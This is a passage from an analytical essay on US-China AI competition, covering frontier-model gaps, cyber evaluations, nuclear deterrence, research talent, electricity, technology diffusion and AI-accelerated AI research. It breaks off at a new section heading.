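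An average over many subjects can also hide the skills that matter most for military power, such as hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

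### Why a lead may not last

A developer that is behind can learn a lot from published methods, or just from knowing that something works. In autumn 2024 OpenAI showed that a model solves harder problems if it uses more computing time to reason before it answers. By January 2025 DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model, R1. According to Stanford HAI, R1 briefly matched the best American system in February.

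Open weights spread capabilities even faster. The capabilities they spread are currently mostly Chinese, so the United States leads only by what its closed models can do beyond the best open one. If the top model were Chinese and open-weight, American companies could use it as easily as Chinese ones.

A developer can also train its model to imitate a rival model's answers to a large number of questions, a method called distillation. This requires access to the rival's service but not to the model's weights. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers, and Huxiu makes the same point. If they are right, some of China's earlier progress depended on access that American companies can restrict, and the gap may widen as those companies restrict it.

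A rival can steal a model's weights and avoid the cost of training it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models as they protect other sensitive information, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. A great power would gain more from the theft than these groups would, because it has the chips to run many copies. But the stolen model would be out of date within a year or so, and the great power would need its own researchers to build the next one.

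Blocking one Chinese company would not stop the others from using these routes. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Kimi model from November 2025, it also noted that more and more Chinese companies were developing models at the domestic frontier.

### Unreleased models and the true gap

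CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. The cryptography announcement concerned unreleased models, so American companies evidently have capabilities that these measurements miss. The companies also restrict access to some capabilities of the models they do release. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cyber security and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

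Unreleased models widen the gap only if American developers hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do:

true gap = public gap + American holding time − Chinese holding time

If American companies keep a new model to themselves for five months and Chinese companies for two, an eight-month gap between public releases means a true gap of eleven months. If both wait equally long, the public gap is accurate. Chinese developers trying to catch up and win customers have a reason to release quickly, but outsiders do not know how long either side waits. A secret Chinese model would not appear in any ranking.

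An unreleased model is also harder to copy. Rivals cannot download it or train on its answers, so they would have to steal it or make the same discoveries independently. But it brings in no revenue from customers, and it adds to military power only if the government can use it or its results. In the cryptography case, both companies told the government what they had found, but this did not in itself give the government the models.

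Secrecy also makes the gap hard for the other side to judge. Pruet and colleagues point out that an adversary may find it practically impossible to see a discovery made inside a data centre. Chinese and American leaders could therefore each overlook a real lead held by the other country or fear an imaginary one.

### From a lead in models to a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers think a large enough lead in AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without affecting their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at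 its mercy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the same idea as part of the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence. They do not endorse the argument, but they set out what it has to assume. With one step added from Hendrycks and colleagues, the turning of AI into weapons, the claim depends on five premises:

1. One state builds superintelligence before its rivals.
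2. Its military capability then rises suddenly, so that the rivals cannot stay level by making the same gains a little later.
3. It turns the AI's abilities into usable weapons before the rivals catch up.
4. The weapons take away the rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
5. The rivals do not stop the project before it is finished.

Subnuclear dominance does not depend on the premise about nuclear retaliation, so it is easier to achieve. It is also less decisive, because a nuclear state facing defeat could still threaten to destroy its opponent's cities.

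A sudden rise is possible but uncertain. Pruet and colleagues describe one future in which AI improves gradually as developers add resources, and another in which it improves abruptly. They place "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields, between the two. The cyber and cryptography results look most like spiky AI. Pruet and colleagues also observe that the abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so the developer that reaches one important threshold first may well reach others first.

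Today's frontier gap of eight months seems too small to convert into an advantage in weapons, because a major weapon system takes years to develop and build. A rival that stayed eight months behind would match the leader's current model long before the leader had finished the weapon. Software is the main exception, because a cyberattack or a way to break a code needs no factory. Converting a lead into weapons would also become more plausible if AI greatly shortened hardware development, or if the gap grew because the leader's models were speeding up AI research.

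Pruet and colleagues use undersea sensing to show how faster development could upset military plans. If AI made the field advance ten times as fast from 2030, it would see a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is still building submarines that will need to remain hard to detect for decades.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a slower rise would be decisive, because other states could start their own projects and roughly keep up. They also see a tension between the premises, because the clearer it is that a project will give one state a decisive advantage, the more reason rivals have to sabotage or attack it before it succeeds.

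### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon rejects the premise that AI would take away a rival's ability to retaliate. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its opponent's weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible against a state that has prepared its forces well.

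A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If the opponent has ten missile submarines and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance of sinking each, and would still have to deal with the missiles on land. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so no leader could know whether the estimates were right. The defender can make the attack harder still with decoys and random movements. A cyberattack on the opponent's communications might work, but only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

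Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably and fly among decoys. If missile defence became very good, a state could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the other country in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could even move them into large lakes such as Baikal.

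The discoveries announced in December are relevant to one of these countermeasures. Fearon suggests protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. Encryption now looks a little less dependable, because it may rely on mathematics with unnoticed flaws. The code tables avoid this weakness, because a truly random code contains no pattern for a model to find. The discoveries therefore give nuclear states a reason to check their systems, but they do not undermine the argument.

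Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. Countermeasures take time to build, and Fearon admits that how quickly a state builds them depends on politics and organisation. If AI improved abruptly, a state might be vulnerable for a year or two before its new submarines or decoys were ready. Some countermeasures also raise the risk of accidental war, such as hiding bombs in a rival's ports or launching missiles that cannot be contacted afterwards. But the attacker would also need time to build and deploy whatever the AI designs, and it would be risking its own cities on an untested plan. This makes a deliberate first strike unlikely even while the other state's countermeasures are unfinished.

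Fearon's argument is much less reassuring when the stakes fall short of national survival. He accepts that a state with better AI might temporarily gain a large advantage in conventional war, especially if it could disable an opponent's command systems while protecting its own. For instance, China might use better targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares such a conflict between nuclear-armed states to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk may win, even if its conventional forces are weaker.

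If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how far a great power can fall. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet no country invades it. The United States could lose its lead in AI, and later its economic lead, without facing conquest. In Copeland's terms, the decline would be shallower than it looks from the size of the base alone. The United States could still lose allies, influence and the ability to defend Taiwan. These are serious losses, and in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, nuclear states risked war over less than their own survival.

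### Base or oscillation?

A single model's lead behaves like a power oscillation. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data, and a single release can change the rankings overnight. If a Chinese model took first place next spring, American developers could reasonably expect to regain it with a later release, because they would still have far more compute. A government that treated the loss as the start of a deep decline would repeat the mistake some Americans made over Sputnik.

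However, the United States has held the lead throughout Epoch's data, from 2023 to the end of 2025. A long run of short leads by the same country is unlikely to be luck. Something more lasting must be producing them, most plausibly compute and the people and money to use it. The model lead is a sign of these underlying resources.

Leaders who want to know whether the base is shifting should watch several generations of models, not one ranking. A Chinese lead on non-public tests that lasted a year or more would be worrying for the United States. A gap that kept narrowing steadily after American companies had blocked distillation would also be informative, because Chinese developers would then be closing it with their own research. The change from a gap that had "effectively closed" in spring to one of 18 points in December is not this kind of evidence, because it reflects both new models and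 different tests.

A short lead can still have lasting effects if the leading country uses it to do something its rival cannot easily reverse. Eight months is too short to build a fleet, but it may be long enough for a country to find and repair the flaws in its own software before an opponent has a model that can exploit them.

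## Talent, industry and adoption: the wider base behind an AI lead

Skilled people, as well as computing capacity, have probably contributed a good deal to America's long lead in frontier models. Copeland's list of potential power includes education, so researchers seem to belong there, but unlike mineral deposits, they can move to another country. A student who takes a first degree in Beijing may do her best work in California, and may later return to China.

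### Where leading researchers train and work

The longest-running count of top AI researchers is based on authors at NeurIPS, a large annual conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, extends the series to the 2025 conference with a sample of more than 10,000 authors. It defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they took their first degree.

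| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The Economist applied the same method to a smaller sample of almost 4,000 authors and also found China ahead, by 37 per cent to 32.

China leads because it trains so many researchers, even though it still loses more than it attracts. Of every 100 authors in 2025, 57 took their first degree in China, and about 39 of those work there. In all, 41 work in China, so only about two of them took their first degree elsewhere. The United States depends on attracting other countries' graduates. Of the 34 authors who work there, about 22 took their first degree elsewhere. Only 13 of the 100 took theirs in the United States, and about 12 of them stayed.

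The Carnegie Endowment also reports that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio compares where researchers took their first degree with where they work now. Someone who moved in 2005 counts as much as someone who moved last year, so the ratio doesn't measure current migration.

Measures of researchers' recent movement favour China more. According to The Economist, the share of authors with a Chinese first degree who worked in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 to 28 per cent. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing number of AI researchers returning to China.

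Most established Chinese-origin researchers in the United States have stayed, however. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. This is compatible with The Economist's 28 per cent, because that figure covers graduates of universities in any foreign country and includes people who left soon after finishing their degrees.

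The United States therefore seems to be losing more from students who never come than from researchers who leave. But the few who leave can still matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

DeepSeek shows how much China can now do with people it trained itself. In a Hoover Institution study from June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Johnston and Zegart also found that 70 per cent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they treat this as a failure by the United States to retain people it trained. The sample cannot show that, because people who write papers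 for a Chinese company are likely to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for testing the claim, since they chose their researchers before anyone knew who would leave.

### What a count of authors leaves out

China's share of NeurIPS authors may exaggerate its share of the most useful talent, because conference authors are an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models may encourage them to publish research too. Many of the best American researchers, by contrast, now work for secretive companies.

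Researchers also differ in value much more than chips do. Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the very best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, and that Meta's chief executive has treated top AI researchers as worth billions of dollars. A country could therefore have fewer researchers but most of the best ones. American models remain ahead even though more NeurIPS authors now work in China. This could be because the count misses the best American researchers or because computing capacity makes up for a smaller workforce, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

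The number of researchers still matters, especially for the future. Digital Science, a data firm The Economist cites, finds that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Students make up 47 per cent of China's researchers, against about 30 per cent in the West. Many of them will never work on a frontier model, but they can apply AI in hospitals, banks and factories.

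### Whose base does an emigrant belong to?

A Chinese-born researcher at an American company is part of the American base while she works there. Her employer gets her discoveries first, and American national product includes her output. China paid for her schooling but cannot order her home, so she adds to China's potential power only insofar as she might return.

AI researchers are a less secure asset for the United States than bridges or power stations, because they can leave. By The Economist's figures, about 35 per cent of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, as many as have an American one. Of every 100 authors worldwide, 34 work in the United States, and about 12 of those have a Chinese first degree. If all 12 went to China, the American share would fall to 22 per cent and the Chinese share would rise to 53 per cent. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, only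 about one of the 12 would leave in six years.

A mass departure is unlikely, but the American government could drive some of these people away by making them unwelcome. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants.

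The American government could prevent this part of the decline by changing its visa rules, which it can do within months. It has less control over where students take their first degrees. Only 13 per cent of the authors took theirs in the United States, and better schools would take well over a decade to raise that share. Chinese students also now have good reasons to stay at home whatever Washington does, because they can work on frontier models there in their own language.

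### Electricity, factories and robots

An AI lead also depends on electricity, where China has a large advantage. Ember, a research group that tracks power generation, estimates that China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and America about 4,400. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 TWh, or 0.2 per cent of the American total, so fifty would use about a tenth. China's generation grew by roughly 600 TWh in 2024, more than enough to run all fifty.

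A data centre needs a grid connection at a particular place by a particular date, and its operator may have to wait for transformers, power lines or a new plant. Delays usually come from these local constraints rather than from the country's total electricity supply. China expands its grid on a huge scale every year, so it has the factories and construction crews to do more. In the United States, electricity demand hardly grew for a long period, and the country has to rebuild some of its capacity to expand the grid.

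China is short of good chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three. A War on the Rocks essay adds that China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States and that many of China's reportedly stand unused. The American shortage of electricity looks easier to fix. Gas turbines and transformers take years to order and install, but many companies can make them, whereas only one company makes the lithography machines that China lacks.

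Factories matter because a better design for a drone, a battery or a missile is only potential power until someone builds it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre, 2025) argues that American companies excel in software but have fallen behind China in physical industries. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States.

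An American breakthrough in AI could make China's factories more valuable. Patel argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, because a person can very quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. If a model could learn as a person does, the country best able to mass-produce robots would have much to gain. China would still need access to such a model, but it has usually had something comparable within a year. A good enough robot controller might make spare factory capacity far more valuable, as the spread of the car did for oil fields in the early twentieth century.

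### Ding's argument about diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that most discussion of technology and national power concentrates on the wrong stage. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* focuses on general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises his theory as saying that countries rise to prominence by adopting such technologies broadly, and that dominating a few industries is not enough. The usual theory focuses on leading sectors, the new industries of a period, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. On this theory, the country that dominates these industries first earns high profits from them and pulls ahead.

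Ding's account begins with an invention, which often appears in more than one country at about the same time. To use it well, firms need complementary inventions and people with the right skills, both of which take decades to develop. During this time, a country with many ordinary engineers and good links between its universities and firms adopts the technology more widely than its rivals. Its productivity then grows faster across the economy, and its military power follows in the long run.

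One of Ding's main cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany had the more impressive chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through many kinds of manufacturing and became the leading economy. Ding gives electricity as another example in an interview, South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026). The Soviet Union was among the leading innovators, but by 1970 the United States had spread the technology most widely. Even in the United States, productivity gains came about four decades after the first dynamo, because they depended on later inventions such as the steam turbine.

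Wide adoption can outweigh better technology. Suppose the best AI raises a firm's output by 20 per cent, but in the country that has it, the firms using it produce only a fifth of national output. National output rises by 4 per cent. A second country has a worse AI that raises a firm's output by 15 per cent, but the firms using it produce three-fifths of national output, so national output rises by 9 per cent. Even if the first country improved its AI enough to raise those firms' output by 30 per cent, its national output would rise by only 6 per cent.

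Ding therefore distinguishes innovation capacity, which rankings of laboratories and universities are meant to measure, from diffusion capacity, the ability to get a technology into small businesses in places like Iowa or the Chinese province of Qinghai. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that Washington is preparing for a short race to AGI when it should prepare for a long process of AI adoption.

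If he is right, leaders who fear decline should worry less about the gap in frontier models than about whether their own small firms are adopting AI. Catching up in models gains a rival a few months, but a rival whose whole economy absorbs AI faster will grow faster for decades. This is what Copeland means by entrenched relative stagnation for the state left behind.

It is less clear which country is ahead in adopting AI. Chinese policymakers talk more about adoption than American ones do, as both Brookings and War on the Rocks observe. China's AI+ policy also sets targets for using AI throughout the economy, but the targets don't show how widely AI is used. In an earlier article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding argued that China was much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so observers who looked only at its inventions overestimated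 its rise. The Trump administration's AI plan names slow adoption as the main bottleneck in the United States, but Ding thinks the administration's other policies have done far more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

The strongest objection to Ding is that AI may become less like a tool that firms have to learn to use and more like a worker who learns to fit into the firm. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says AGI will be able to join an economy immediately, by whatever means skilled and enterprising immigrants already do.

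Patel goes further and expects AGI to be easier to bring into a company than a person. It could read the company's documents and messages in minutes, and one copy could pass on what it had learned to all the others. An employer cannot be sure how good a job candidate is, but a company that had tested one copy of a model would know how well the others would work. Patel dismisses slow diffusion as an excuse for the modest economic effects of the models available in December 2025, when he was writing. He thinks firms held back from buying more AI because it could not yet learn on the job.

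*The real AI deploys itself* goes further, arguing that enough expert labour could overcome most barriers to adoption. Consultants can redesign a firm's procedures, salespeople can win over nervous managers, and lobbyists can get rules changed. Such people are scarce today, but a sufficiently capable AI could do the work of as many as its developer wanted. Companies that still resisted AI would then lose business to competitors that adopted it.

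The historical record supports Ding. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the process for AI into stages, with better models first, then products that make them usable, then early adoption and wider changes. Software engineers, for instance, could make little use of the models' abilities until companies built coding agents around them.

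But we can't infer from the history of tools what would happen with a technology that could do the adapting itself. Factory owners were slow to adopt electricity partly because they had to replace the steam engine's shafts and belts and rearrange the machines around separate motors. A model that works through a computer needs no new building. Byrnes's comparison is therefore persuasive for work that people already do on a screen, but weaker for farming, construction and most manufacturing, where even a brilliant newcomer needs machines. It also leaves out the law. Even highly skilled immigrant doctors need a licence to practise, and a hospital will want to know who is liable when an AI makes a mistake.

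Like immigrants, AI workers would arrive in limited numbers, because every copy needs chips. If AI spread as quickly as Patel expects of AGI, the number of copies a country could run would soon limit its adoption. The United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Patel's reply therefore makes the American lead in chips look more valuable, even though Ding's theory suggests that the American lead in models is less valuable than it seems. Under either view, using AI for physical production also requires factories and electricity, and China is ahead in both.

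If Patel's explanation for slow adoption is right, spending on AI should rise about as fast as the models become able to do whole jobs. If Ding's is right, spending should lag behind the models' abilities for years, and the lag should be shorter in countries with more engineers outside the leading companies.

### Five races

Since adoption and invention can favour different countries, it makes little sense to ask who is winning "the" AI race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, describes five races and credits the scheme to earlier work by Kahl, Mitre and Joel Predd. Kahl and Mitre's essay gives an assessment of the American position in each:

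1. **Developing AGI.** The United States has a narrow lead, which Kahl and Mitre think is fragile.
2. **Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence services.** American agencies buy slowly and get new models late. China requires civilian companies to cooperate with its armed forces, which Kahl and Mitre regard as a structural advantage.
3. **Adopting AI in the economy.** American companies are strong in software and Chinese ones in manufacturing.
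4. **Supplying the rest of the world with AI.** American companies concentrate on rich countries, while China offers poorer ones subsidised systems that are good enough for their purposes.
5. **Avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.** Both countries are tempted to take risks in order to stay ahead.

The first race mostly concerns potential power, the second military power and the third economic power. The fourth affects how much each country can rely on others, and resembles a contest for allies. The fifth does not fit Copeland's scales, because a disaster could weaken both countries at once.

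Kahl and Mitre's judgement about the second race is the least certain. It rests on how the two governments organise their dealings with companies, not on what their armed forces can do with AI, and an order to cooperate does not guarantee that the cooperation works. But they are right more generally that the United States could be first to AGI and still get less out of it than China does, in its factories or its armed forces.

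Jackson adds that the country that reaches AGI second could still end up ahead. He expects accidents and misuse to impose continuing costs, so a country's advantage depends on the benefit left after these costs. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but, with costs 5 per cent lower than the winner's, eventually overtakes it.

How soon the runner-up overtakes the winner depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner starts three years earlier. If the winner's costs are 90 a year, it keeps 10 while the runner-up keeps 14.5, and the runner-up overtakes it in total after a little less than ten years. If the winner's costs are only 20, it keeps 80 and the runner-up 81, and overtaking takes 243 years. Jackson's argument therefore matters little unless AI accidents consume most of the gains from AI.

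### The balance outside AI

AI is only one part of what either country could bring to a long rivalry. The table below compares the rest, using rounded figures for 2024. Military spending figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and electricity figures come from Ember. The World Bank supplies GDP, population and Chinese manufacturing figures, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) supplies those for American manufacturing. Figures at market rates convert Chinese output into dollars at the ordinary exchange rate, while those at purchasing power parity (PPP) adjust for the lower cost of many things in China. The scores on Beckley's net measure are calculated from the GDP and population rows.

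| Measure, 2024 | Kind of power | United States | China | China as % of US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending | Military | $997 billion | $314 billion | 31 | SIPRI |
| GDP, market rates | Economic | $29 trillion | $18.7 trillion | 64 | World Bank |
| GDP, PPP | Economic | $29 trillion | $38 trillion | 131 | World Bank |
| Beckley's measure, market rates | Economic, net of costs | 2,470 | 250 | 10 | Calculated |
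| Beckley's measure, PPP | Economic, net of costs | 2,470 | 1,020 | 41 | Calculated |
| Manufacturing output (value added) | Economic | $2.9 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 162 | BEA, World Bank |
| Electricity generated | Economic | 4,400 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 227 | Ember |
| Population | Potential, in part | 340 million | 1,410 million | 415 | World Bank |

China's strength ranges from a tenth of America's to more than four times as much, depending on the measure. Beckley's measure gives the lowest figures because it squares GDP. Switching from market exchange rates to PPP doubles China's GDP, so it quadruples China's score on that measure.

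Market exchange rates are better for judging what China can buy abroad, such as foreign chips, and PPP is better for judging what it can produce at home. Comparing military spending requires a mix of the two. If everything the Chinese armed forces buy were as cheap as Chinese goods in general, their budget would be worth about $640 billion at American prices. That is probably too high because, although soldiers' pay is much lower in China, advanced electronics are not much cheaper. Annual spending is also a poor measure of the ships, aircraft and experience that a country has built up, where the United States has had a long head start.

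Copeland's theory depends more on the trend than on the level, and even the two GDP rows show opposite trends. At market rates, China's GDP was about three-quarters of America's in 2021 and less than two-thirds in 2024. China's real output grew faster in those years, but the yuan weakened against the dollar and prices rose much more in the United States. At PPP, China kept gaining. An American official could therefore conclude from the market-rate series that the danger has passed, even though the PPP series shows China pulling further ahead.

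### Who is declining?

American leaders who look at manufacturing can conclude that their country has the weaker industrial base. China makes 60 per cent more manufactured goods by value than the United States, generates more than twice as much electricity and installs more than eight times as many industrial robots. The United States could fight a short war with the forces it already has, but in a long one it would have to replace ships, missiles and drones. As the Soviet Union showed in 1942, it matters a great deal which side can build more. Expanding the American base would take many years, because new shipyards and machine-tool makers also need trained workers. Japan and South Korea, which are both allies and major industrial powers, could help sooner, but their factories are within range of Chinese missiles.

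Chinese leaders have different measures to worry about. Their country has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and cannot yet make the best chips. Its population has been shrinking since 2022, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would fall to about 1.26 billion by 2050, while America's would rise to about 380 million. China would still have more than three times as many people, but a growing share of them will be too old to work. No policy can quickly reverse this, because a child born next year will not start work until the 2040s. If AI turns out to be the main source of growth, Chinese leaders could expect their country to fall behind in the technology and in the number of workers at the same time.

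Each government can therefore find real evidence that its own country is declining, because nobody knows how much each measure will matter. If AGI arrives soon and spreads quickly through office work and research, the chip gap will matter most, and China has more reason to worry. If AI spreads slowly, or mainly makes factories more productive, the United States does. A government that is unsure may plan for the future in which it does worst.

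Copeland's theory gives priority to American fears because the United States still has the stronger armed forces. China's fears also matter in the theory, because when there are only two great powers, the weaker one may also attack.

Each country's response to its own weakness can also worsen the other's. Kahl and Mitre note that Beijing sees automation as a solution to its ageing workforce, and automation on that scale will need many chips. American export controls protect the US lead in computing but threaten China's plan to automate as its population shrinks. China responds by making more of everything at home, which adds to the industrial advantage that worries Washington.

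## If AI does the research: how fast potential power could become military power

In Copeland's cases, leaders had years to watch a rival's potential power become military power, as German leaders did with Russia before 1914. That gave them time to look for a remedy and to plan a war. AI could remove much of this delay if it took over the research that turns people, knowledge and raw materials into better machines.

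The argument that it will do so has three steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so better models arrive sooner.
2. Better models speed up other research and production, including the development of weapons.
3. A state that starts slightly ahead gets these benefits first, uses them to move faster, and pulls away.

The steps can fail separately. AI could become brilliant at AI research, for example, and its owner could still wait years for a shipyard.

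### What an intelligence explosion is

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a broader term, recursive self-improvement, for any process in which AI helps build better AI, even if people still do most of the work or the gains soon run out. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which capabilities grow rapidly.

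Many models of the process use one equation, in which *A* is the AI's capability and *k* is a constant:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

If *r* is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage falls as the AI improves, and if *r* is above 1, the percentage rises.

Economists have adapted a theory of growth to estimate *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour is the available compute multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. Two things hold progress back. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their results. The theory represents this by raising the amount of labour to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. New ideas also get harder to find, and β (beta) measures how quickly. Then:

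*r* = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, *r* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.7 instead, *r* is 0.8 and AI research slows down in percentage terms, even though AI does all of it.

When *r* is above 1, the equation predicts infinite capability on a definite date, which nobody expects to happen. Ord's explanation is that improvement comes in steps, each of which takes some "generation time". This may be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. The faster kinds of improvement will probably run out soon unless the slower ones advance too. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, settle at a new and much faster rate, and finally level off. That could happen far above human ability, or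 early because of poor training data or flaws in the first AI.

### What AI now adds to AI research

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main result, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the increase. On that estimate, the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

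The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

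AI use inside AI companies has grown quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Over the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Both figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and they could use a lot of it without discovering much.

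Productivity estimates are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that nobody outside the company knows what this figure means or how carefully Anthropic ran the poll. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8 per cent of the days they contributed, they finished work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier, the share was 2 per cent. AI judges estimated the hours, and Epoch treats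 the result as an upper limit on the time saved.

If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of research labour, so quadrupling each researcher's output only doubles the pace of progress. Nobody knows the true value of λ, but similar diminishing returns must occur wherever many researchers compete for the same computers to run their experiments.

There is also evidence against a wider acceleration. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos Preview's jump in ability. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, published that June, Brand examined papers and abstracts in a large online archive. He found that papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that mathematicians were making as many errors as in 2022. Output per author had risen,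 but mostly because teams had grown. That autumn, an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Brand's results are now weak evidence about mathematics, but they are still a reason to doubt the second step of the argument, since most sciences had shown no comparable jump.

### How forecasters disagree

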